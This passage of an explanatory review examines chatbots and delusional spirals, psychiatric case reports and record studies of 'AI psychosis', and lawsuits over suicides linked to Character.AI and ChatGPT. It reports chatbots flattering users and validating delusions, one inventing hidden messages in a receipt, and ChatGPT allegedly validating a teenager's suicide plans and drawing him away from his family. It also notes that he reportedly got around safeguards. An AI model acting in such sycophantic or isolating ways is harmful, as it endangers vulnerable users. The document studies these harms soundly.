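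The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but lost half its force in less than one turn, while the chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, while its influence on the user raised the odds of a delusional message from them by nearly half. This is plausible because much of the text in a chatbot's context is its own. The Bayesian model leaves out this effect, since its sycophantic chatbot responds only to the user's current belief and latest opinion. If the finding holds, even a less flattering chatbot would need to be able to abandon a false story it had already helped to write.

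Mehta and colleagues are careful not to call this proof that chatbots cause delusions. They show that the chatbot's earlier messages help to predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own history predicts. Something else could still influence both. For instance, a user might become increasingly delusional during a sleepless night for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and the chatbot's replies would partly reflect the change before the user's next message did. The labels also describe only what people typed, which may differ from what they believed. An experiment could settle whether chatbots cause delusions, but it would be unethical to try to induce them. Users' own accounts are consistent with the logs, though this is limited evidence. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral, and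 Moore and colleagues, whose study includes many of the same people, report that the accounts match the transcripts.

### How psychiatrists describe the loop

Psychiatrists have proposed similar loops, with more attention to who the user is. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe "bidirectional belief amplification", in which the chatbot's sycophancy, role-play and human-like manner interact with the user's ordinary biases, such as a preference for information that fits what they already think. People with psychosis also tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot to friends who could reject them, and so lose the friends' corrections. Two of the psychiatrists on the team report seeing similar dynamics in their own clinics.

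The team tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of the LLM GPT-4o-mini played a user who wondered why colleagues had not invited them to lunch, and another played a chatbot. Paranoia on each side predicted paranoia in the other's next message. But the researchers had instructed the copies to adopt various personas, some paranoid or likely to reinforce paranoia. No human took part, so the simulation shows that an LLM will readily continue a paranoid conversation, but not whether a person would. Dohnány and colleagues describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

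*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, accept the term only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs to share. They propose an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot picks up the user's style and vocabulary, validates what the user thinks, and generates new material tailored to the user's history and fears. In one case they cite, a user asked a chatbot to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages, and the chatbot purported to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil.

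The man with the receipt acquired new beliefs, which does not happen in the Bayesian model. There the chatbot supplies evidence on a question that stays the same for all 100 rounds, and the user only becomes more or less sure of the answer. A delusion that grows by adding beliefs may be harder to give up than a single mistaken answer, since each new detail seems to confirm the rest, but nobody has tested this with chatbots.

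The accounts also differ on why some people spiral and others don't. In the Bayesian model, two identical users can talk to the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions purely by chance. Hudon and Stip (2025) instead draw on psychiatry's standard stress-vulnerability model, in which illness develops when stress meets an existing susceptibility. Augustin and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may either amplify an existing psychosis or catalyze new delusions in someone who was previously healthy. For previously healthy people, they think the way people are drawn into conspiracy theories or cults may be a better guide than theories of schizophrenia.

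The psychiatric view fits the rarity of spirals better, but the Bayesian model shows that a person need not be ill or foolish to be misled. The two are compatible, since a tendency to jump to conclusions would mean a multiplier above 1.5 for each report. With a multiplier of 3, a user would pass 99% confidence after five net supporting reports instead of twelve.

They imply different remedies, though. The simulated user would recover if the chatbot gave her balanced evidence for long enough. But Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often fails, and Augustin and colleagues cite research in which clinicians dealing with delusions in a crisis focused more on what the person believed and how it affected them than on disputing it. A chatbot that simply switched from agreeing to arguing might therefore do little for someone whose belief was already fixed.

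## What medical records show about chatbots and psychosis

In 2023, before psychiatrists had any cases to report, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial suggesting that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, he reasoned that the conversations seem real while few users understand the technology behind them, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. Østergaard also invented examples of what a doctor might hear. In one, a patient stays up all night with a chatbot, comes up with a plan to save the planet from carbon emissions and emails it to Al Gore.

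At that point he had a hypothesis but no cases. Users, and especially their relatives, then began writing to him about delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, and he called on psychiatrists to publish case reports. Case reports can show what else was happening in a patient's life, which press stories often leave out, but they can't show how common a problem is.

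### Ms. A's illness and relapse

*You're Not Crazy*, by Joseph Pierre and three colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, is one of the first such reports. It describes Ms. A, the 26-year-old who went looking for a digital version of her dead brother. Pierre's team had her chat logs as well as her medical history.

The chatbot warned Ms. A that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also produced a long list of his online traces and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". She had partly requested this style by asking it to use "magical realism energy". As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

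Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and speaking rapidly. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped her stimulant, tapered her antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. The delusions went away on the third, and she left after seven days.

Many other things in her history could explain the episode. Besides losing sleep, she had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, took a prescription stimulant and described herself as prone to "magical thinking". Pierre and colleagues think the episode could have been a brief psychotic disorder or a mania fuelled by lack of sleep.

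After she went home, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant. She started using ChatGPT again, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler and had it act as a therapist. By then the app had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after sleeping little while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

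When Ms. A relapsed, her delusions returned largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a coincidental role for the chatbot, but they still conclude from the first set of logs that it "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role". Both readings can be right. Ms. A could evidently become psychotic without much validation, at least once she had been ill before, but the validation could still have done harm the first time. The relapse also can't isolate a cause, because she was again taking the stimulant, losing sleep and using the chatbot, this time without the antipsychotic.

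### The search of Danish psychiatric notes

In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard looked for more cases in the notes of 53,974 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. They searched 10.7 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings supplied by ChatGPT.

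The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers independently read each note for signs that a chatbot might have contributed to the patient's symptoms, then discussed any disagreements. They found such signs in 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. Mania, obsessions, depression and several other categories had fewer than five patients each. Privacy rules kept the team from describing individual cases.

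The criteria for inclusion were broad. A patient could qualify by asking a chatbot about suicide methods or using one to count calories obsessively, though some of these patients might have done the same with a search engine. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Olsen and colleagues don't treat the 38 cases as proof that chatbots caused harm or as an estimate of how often harm occurs.

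Mentions of chatbots became more frequent over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology, but he fears that the study found only "the tip of the iceberg".

### The Vanderbilt study

The largest study so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. They used the centre's records to find out how common this was, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, by Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026.

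The records covered 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The team searched them for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, which left 73. Three raters then read the notes and sorted the patients into three groups. Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, gives the fullest account of the results:

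| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "AI psychosis": chatbot use made symptoms worse | 28 | 61% |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 18% |
| Delusions about AI, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 29% |

The first group amounts to 0.013% of all the patients, or about one in 7,700. That is not the risk of using a chatbot, because most of the 215,712 had no psychosis and nobody knows how many of them used one. (OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania has a different denominator again.)

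The third group, patients with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, is the most useful part of the design. A man who has never opened a chatbot can still believe that an AI is reading his thoughts, much as he might once have believed it of a satellite. Counting every psychotic patient with a delusion about AI could therefore have doubled the total without identifying anyone else harmed by a chatbot. However, some patients in this group may have used chatbots, since their records may show no use only because nobody asked.

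### Trigger, amplifier or object

The raters also judged what part the chatbot had played in each of the 28 cases of "AI psychosis", using four roles proposed by Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and the psychiatrist John Torous. A catalyst, or trigger, brings on new symptoms in someone who was healthy. An amplifier worsens existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas. A co-author builds a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. The chatbot can also be the object of a delusion, as when Ms. A believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

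The chatbot was an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six and a catalyst in three. Reports of the study differ on the remaining case. Лищук lists the chatbot as a co-author, while Lee's *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026) lists the case as unclassified.

The boundaries between these roles are blurry, and nobody has validated the rating system clinically. Ms. A's first episode would fit three of the roles. The chatbot might be a catalyst because she had never been psychotic, an amplifier because she was already sleepless and searching for her brother, or a co-author because the story grew over a night of messages.

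Most of the 28 were in their first episode, and the chatbot mostly amplified symptoms that already existed. These findings are compatible because the amplifier role includes early symptoms that precede a full episode, as Lehrer points out in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*. Someone can have suspicions for months before seeing a doctor.

Chatbot use can also grow after psychosis has begun. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission", and who avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks on an antipsychotic he had improved little, and he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. This chatbot use cannot have started his psychosis, but it might have helped to prolong it.

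### Why first episodes stand out

Sheffield thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about strange new experiences. This is plausible, since someone having their first episode has no earlier ones to help them recognise it and may ask a chatbot what is happening.

However, differences in how doctors interview patients could produce the same pattern. Doctors tend to interview first-episode patients at greater length, as Lee notes, so they are more likely to hear about a chatbot. That would move some patients from the third group into the first. If doctors had missed the chatbot use of just two of the 17 first-episode patients, and both had delusions about AI, the difference between those two groups would no longer be statistically significant.

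The finding is also hard to interpret because the patients with "AI psychosis" were significantly younger than the others. Psychosis usually begins in early adulthood, and young adults are also keen users of chatbots. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data from the research organisation RAND in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. The comparison with neutral users partly addresses this problem, because they used chatbots too, but there were only 17 of them, three in a first episode. The finding deserves a larger study. For now, it gives doctors a reason to ask young patients about chatbots, but it does not establish chatbot use as a risk factor.

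### What the release of GPT-4o explains

Of the 28 cases of "AI psychosis", 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues point this out because GPT-4o was known for its sycophancy. But the months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so about 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen there even if cases had been spread evenly over time.

Eight extra cases is more than chance would readily produce. But there was no reason to expect an even spread, because ChatGPT came out the day before the study period began and then grew enormously. Suppose that its use among these patients rose in a straight line from zero, and that the danger per user never changed. The release came 17.4 months into a period of about 40.4 months, so

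share of all use after the release = 1 − (17.4 / 40.4)² ≈ 0.81

and 81% of 28 is about 23 cases. The study found 24. Real growth did not follow a straight line, but this is enough to show that the timing needs no special explanation from GPT-4o.

The dates also don't reliably show which model a patient used. ChatGPT was the matching search term in only 15 of the 28 cases, and a patient who fell ill in 2025 may have used a rival product. Doctors were also reading more about "AI psychosis" in the news, which gave them more reason to record it. GPT-4o may well have been more dangerous than other models, but these 24 cases are hardly evidence of that. To test this, researchers would need to know which model each patient used and how many similar patients used it without falling ill.

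### Why the counts may be too low or misleading

Both studies depend on what clinicians chose to write down, and they evidently wrote little about chatbots. Only about one in 430 of the Danish patients had a note mentioning one. At Vanderbilt, the researchers found just 17 patients with psychosis and neutral chatbot use in more than three years. Far more patients must have used chatbots, but doctors don't routinely ask and patients may not mention it. People who never reach a psychiatrist don't appear at all. The Danish search would also have missed notes that named Gemini or Claude without using the word "chatbot".

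A doctor may know that a patient uses a chatbot but not what the patient discusses with it. *The Parallel Consultation* treats the content of these conversations as missing clinical evidence. The notes can record that a patient "talks to ChatGPT" without showing whether the chatbot endorsed the patient's beliefs or urged them to see a doctor.

Selective recording makes the proportions unreliable too. A psychiatrist will probably note that a patient thinks ChatGPT is God, but has little reason to note that a patient asked it for a recipe. The 38 harmful cases among 126 Danish patients therefore don't mean that chatbots harm three in ten psychiatric patients who use them.

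Some of the recorded cases may not be harms from chatbots. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of the day, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* recounts that patients in earlier decades believed the radio and television were sending them secret messages. A chatbot's presence in a delusion therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot caused harm. But when a patient has been talking to the chatbot, it can answer questions about the delusion, which a television can't do, so Ms. A's logs are better evidence than a one-line note.

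The Vanderbilt label "AI psychosis" also involves a causal judgment, because raters applied it when they thought, from the notes, that chatbot use had made a patient's symptoms worse. According to Lee, Sheffield acknowledges that the study can't establish whether AI use causes or worsens psychosis. Raters thought harm was likely in the 28 cases, but the records don't show how those patients would have fared without a chatbot.

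Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a surge of patients after reading about "AI psychosis" in the news. In Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he says the surge never came and that what emergency departments and clinics are seeing "seems very different" from the press coverage. His experience fits the Vanderbilt figures fairly well. At one recorded case per 7,700 patients, a clinic with 1,000 patients would have about a one in eight chance of recording any cases over the same period. Other hospitals might find fewer cases than Vanderbilt, which studied the question because its staff had already noticed such patients.

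In *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, Morrin plans to examine how often chatbots appear in the notes of a London mental health service and whether their use seems connected to psychotic symptoms. Data from a second health system would help, but existing notes can miss chatbot use when doctors didn't ask about it.

### Press reports and the name "AI psychosis"

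Much of the remaining evidence comes from journalists. Hamilton Morrin's 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* drew on 20 media reports, compared with 17 cases in the 2025 preprint. According to *First major study on ‘AI psychosis’ suggests chatbots can encourage delusions*, the review concluded that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking, though possibly only in people who are already vulnerable. Reporters choose dramatic stories and rarely have a full medical history. A person described in a newspaper as previously healthy may have had symptoms, or taken drugs, that a psychiatrist would have asked about. The review is therefore better evidence of what these episodes look like than of who is at risk.

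Psychiatrists also disagree about what to call the phenomenon. Bergson and colleagues use "AI psychosis" and describe it as "an infrequent but real phenomenon". Lee reports that Iris Sommer, who was not involved in their study, found the number of cases surprisingly small and urged caution with the term. Pierre and colleagues use the more cautious "AI-associated psychosis". Torous and colleagues instead ask what the chatbot did in each case. This is more informative than any single label if doctors can agree on the answer.

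Besides the small numbers, another reason for a cautious name is that a label mentioning only AI leaves out other factors. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour and treatment, not the primary cause. "AI psychosis" would describe that illness poorly, and Ms. A's doctors could as easily have named hers after the stimulant or the lost sleep. The word "psychosis" may also be too broad. Lehrer suggests that delusional disorder, in which a person has lasting delusions without other prominent psychotic symptoms, is probably the closest existing diagnosis for many cases, though Ms. A's racing speech and disorganised state went well beyond it.

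Because there is no agreed diagnosis, doctors record these patients under existing ones, such as the "unspecified psychosis" on Ms. A's discharge papers, and researchers have to find them by keyword search. Sheffield wants psychiatrists to ask patients regularly how, and how much, they use AI. If psychiatrists recorded the answers for every patient, including those who use AI only for everyday tasks such as finding recipes, researchers could finally compare users with non-users, whatever name the profession settles on.

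## Suicide and self-harm: the cases and the lawsuits

Most of the public evidence about chatbots and suicide comes from lawsuits. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, may quote months of conversation that no doctor ever saw. But the family's lawyers choose the passages that help their case, and the company's lawyers do the same when they answer. No court has tested either side's account of the deaths below, so most of the details are allegations. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 to reach a crisis line.)

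### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as celebrities, fictional heroes or therapists. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies. The app's age rating was 12 and over until August 2024.

Sewell Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, later sued, and the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarizes her account. Setzer talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters, which he felt he had fallen in love with. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety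 and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, wrote to the character again and died by suicide.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. The company said that it cared "deeply about the safety of our users" and wanted to offer an "engaging and safe" space, according to the Free Speech Center. In court, its lawyers argued mainly that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's replies as speech and that the app is not legally a product. Neither argument addressed what had caused the death, and either could have defeated much of the suit even if everything Garcia alleged was true.

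Setzer's decline came after he started using the app, which fits Garcia's explanation. But mood disorders often begin in adolescence, and a boy who was becoming ill might have turned to a chatbot because he felt worse. The therapist's view also shows how easily people blame a teenager's decline on whatever technology they know he uses, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming the app too.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

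Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegations that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework, then started to confide in it, until it became his "confidant and therapist". His parents say that it validated his plans to die and gave him practical information that it should have withheld. An OpenAI spokesperson offered the family sympathy and said the company was reviewing the suit.

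OpenAI filed its formal answer in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that the full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. Other parts of the answer appear in Insurance Journal (2025), PC Gamer and *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The two sides' main claims compare as follows:

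| The Raines allege | OpenAI answers |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who understood Adam and isolated him from his family. | ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help, including from "trusted individuals". |
| OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, but the company never stopped the conversations. | Adam tried to get round the safeguards and did not heed warnings, and other people failed to respond to his obvious distress. |
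| His death was the predictable result of deliberate design choices. | He had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and he misused the product. |

Both sides' counts could be accurate. The Raines also say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as OpenAI's system flagged Adam for mentioning it. But a reply that recommends a crisis line can mention suicide, so the 1,275 may include many of the 100 referrals OpenAI counted. A hundred good replies would not excuse one that encouraged him to die. The counts don't show what the other replies contained or how Adam took them.

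OpenAI says the passages that the family quoted "require more context", according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam, who had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

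OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts rests on what Adam told the chatbot. If he was right, he was already vulnerable, which makes other explanations of his death more plausible. It does not show that he would have died that spring without ChatGPT, since most people who have suicidal thoughts never die by suicide. The unusually flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew cannot have contributed, because it was released two weeks after Adam died on April 11.

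### How a chatbot might contribute to a suicide

Both families describe growing dependence. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for other ChatGPT users and their families list the features they believe encourage it: stored personal details, human mannerisms, flattery, prompts to keep talking and availability at any hour. Garcia (2025) told US senators that a chatbot's memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Unlike a friend, a chatbot can go over the same despair every night without needing sleep or tiring of the subject. But heavy use may also be a symptom of an existing illness, as it may have been for Setzer.

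A chatbot could also make it less likely that anyone else finds out a user is suicidal. The Raines allege that ChatGPT drew Adam away from the people close to him. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar allegation from the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas, who say ChatGPT goaded him to ignore his family before he died by suicide. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to talk to people he trusted. Both could have happened over months of conversation. Setzer's parents and therapist didn't know what he was using the app for, so they could have missed the danger even if the chatbot never discouraged him from talking to them.

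On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post about people in distress that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. This is plausible, since after several months the context may contain thousands of lines in which the chatbot has acted as an intimate friend, and these compete with its safety training. Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's own earlier messages strongly affect its later ones is consistent with this, though they studied delusional messages rather than suicidal ones. OpenAI was describing its safeguards in general, so its statement does not show that they failed in Adam's conversations.

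A chatbot could pass a test made up of single questions and still respond unsafely to someone who has talked to it every day for months. In one such test, Ryan McBain, a policy researcher, and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, after asking clinicians to rate how dangerous it would be to answer each one. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions, but their answers varied when a high-risk question was slightly more indirect.

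Finally, the plaintiffs allege that the companies could have intervened and did not. The Raines say that OpenAI already had the technology to stop dangerous conversations or pass them to a human reviewer, since it blocked requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI answers that people around Adam failed to respond to his distress. But those people hadn't seen his messages, and by the family's count, OpenAI's system had flagged more than 200 of them.

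Alerting someone has drawbacks too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide in a given week, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, so calling a parent or the police every time would mean more than a million alerts a week. Many would be false alarms, and some people would stop confiding in anyone. Sending only repeatedly flagged conversations to a human reviewer would produce far fewer alerts. Adam's conversations would probably have been reviewed under that rule, though nobody can say whether a review would have saved him.

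### When delusion leads to violence

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawyers for his estate allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him and told him that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. They also acknowledge that he had divorced and had struggled with alcohol, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If their account is accurate, a delusion that ChatGPT reinforced led to the death of someone who was not part of the conversation. In response to the suit from Soelberg's estate, OpenAI first asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because Adams's estate had already sued in a California state court.

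In another lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended for about three weeks while the court considered a longer ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary order is a precaution and does not mean the judge found ChatGPT responsible.

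### Whether a chatbot is a product or speech

The families mostly rely on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable even if it wasn't careless, so it matters whether a chatbot is a product. American courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products. For example, in a case over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing, the court held that the harm came from the game's ideas, which product liability did not cover.

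Anne Conway, the judge in Garcia's case, dealt with this by separating the app from what its characters wrote. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a person hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft sued, claiming that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court there treated the app as a product because the alleged defect was in the app and not in any idea it conveyed. Conway likewise held in May 2025 that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design. Garcia had complained, among other things, that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and had characters imitate human mannerisms.

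This distinction is easy to apply to an age check, which doesn't depend on what a character writes. It is harder to apply to mannerisms or flattery, because a chatbot can only flatter in words. A company might argue that a claim about sycophancy is a complaint about what the chatbot wrote. The family could reply that the company trained the model to agree with everyone on any subject, which looks much more like a design decision than an opinion.

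The companies' other main defence is the First Amendment's protection of speech. Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive the chatbot's replies. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to do for young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the replies were speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words from an LLM express anything. Conway left the question open, although Bloomberg Law later wrote that she had rejected the free-speech argument.

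Supporters of free speech criticised the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the decision "misses the mark", and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* objects that Conway gave the issue only a cursory analysis, although the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. They have a point, since people read a chatbot's replies for their meaning, much as they read a novel. But a chatbot, unlike a novelist, replies directly to a reader who is in despair. Someone who privately encouraged a suicidal teenager to die could not expect to escape every legal consequence by arguing that they used only words. Even if courts decide that a chatbot's replies are speech, they will still have to decide how much protection that speech deserves.

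In the Raine case, OpenAI also relies on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. The law was written with users' posts in mind, so it seems a poor fit for a chatbot, which composes its own replies. But a lawyer could point out that those replies draw on other people's text and respond to the user's prompts.

### Defective design and missing warnings

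In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, a plaintiff can prove that a design is defective in two main ways: by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The second test usually involves comparing the product with a safer version the company could have made. For ChatGPT, that might be a version that stopped discussing suicide after repeated signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI could answer that such a version would also abandon people whom the conversation was helping.

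Failure to warn is a separate claim. Under Florida law, as Conway explained it, a plaintiff has to prove that the missing warning led to the injury. The claim therefore fails if the plaintiff would have ignored a warning or already knew about the danger. Garcia says she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. Warnings to parents could be more useful than warnings to users, because a parent who reads one can take the phone away. The warning banner that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested did little for users.

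Garcia also sued for negligence, which requires her to show that the company owed her son a duty of care. Florida courts generally hold someone liable for another person's suicide only if they had such a duty, as a hospital does towards a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had custody of her son. Conway still found that she had sufficiently alleged a duty, because the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing its app and could control that risk.

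John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, argues against strict liability, which would make AI companies pay for harm even when they were not at fault. He says courts can't weigh all the consequences of such a rule, and that it could discourage systems whose benefits are large but hard to see. The concern is reasonable, since courts won't hear from people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide. It is a weaker objection to negligence liability, because a company that took reasonable care would not have to pay.

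### What counts as a cause

A family that proves a defect must still prove that the defect contributed to the death. One test is whether the death would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Soelberg's estate alleges that the killings would not have occurred "but for" his "relationship" with ChatGPT.

California juries usually decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it normally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened anyway. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would therefore not be enough to clear OpenAI, because a jury could find that both his history and the chatbot were substantial factors. To win on this point, OpenAI would have to persuade the jury that ChatGPT's part was trivial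 or that he would have died anyway.

(The phrase also appears in Conway's ruling, but there it concerns Google. She was considering whether Google had given Character Technologies enough help to be liable alongside it, and she allowed that claim to go ahead. She did not apply the test to Setzer's death.)

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. This can produce an odd result when the evidence is statistical. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 heavy users of a chatbot would have died by suicide in a given year without it, and that 15 actually did. (These numbers are invented.) The chatbot's share of the deaths would be

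(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3

On these figures alone, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death would be only one in three, so all 15 families would lose their cases, even though it caused five of the deaths. That chance exceeds one half only when the chatbot more than doubles the risk. In practice, a family would also have the chat logs, which could show that the user was recovering until the chatbot intervened, or that he had already made up his mind before first mentioning suicide to it.

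A company can also argue that the suicide itself broke the causal link between its conduct and the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act for which nobody else is responsible, though many make exceptions when the defendant had custody of the person or caused a mental illness that left them unable to resist the impulse. The second exception may be why the lawyers who petitioned for coordination described the harm in all eight of their cases as including "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not an established diagnosis. The term fits the Raine case poorly, because the reported allegations there concern a confidant that encouraged suicide, not a false belief. The Raines' own lawyers did not write the petition. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) notes that the parents in the Shamblin case do allege that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness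 as well as his suicide.

OpenAI, whose terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm, argues that Adam's misuse caused or contributed to his death. Misuse can break the causal chain, but usually only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to crisis lines, so it clearly foresaw that some users would be suicidal. OpenAI has a better argument in its claim, reported by The Decoder, that Adam got around the safeguards by repeatedly disguising his intentions. His parents could use the same claim against OpenAI, since a safeguard that a distressed 16-year-old can get around is arguably defective. A California jury could accept both arguments in part, because it can divide responsibility between the parties by percentage.

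### Where the litigation stands

Garcia's case never reached a jury. Conway's May 2025 ruling dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest proceed. Eric Goldman, a law professor, predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the decision would encourage more suits, and more followed. He also warned that early wins like this one might offer plaintiffs "false hope".

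In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The parties did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the court filings.

A settlement does not establish whether a chatbot caused a death. A company may pay because it expects to lose, but also because a trial would be expensive, would make its internal documents public and might produce a ruling that other families could use. Families may settle, for example, to avoid weeks of hearing strangers argue about their child. After the settlement, Conway's views on products and speech remain those of a single trial judge, and other courts may follow or ignore them. Her ruling isn't evidence of what happened to Setzer either,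 because she had to treat Garcia's allegations as true when she made it.

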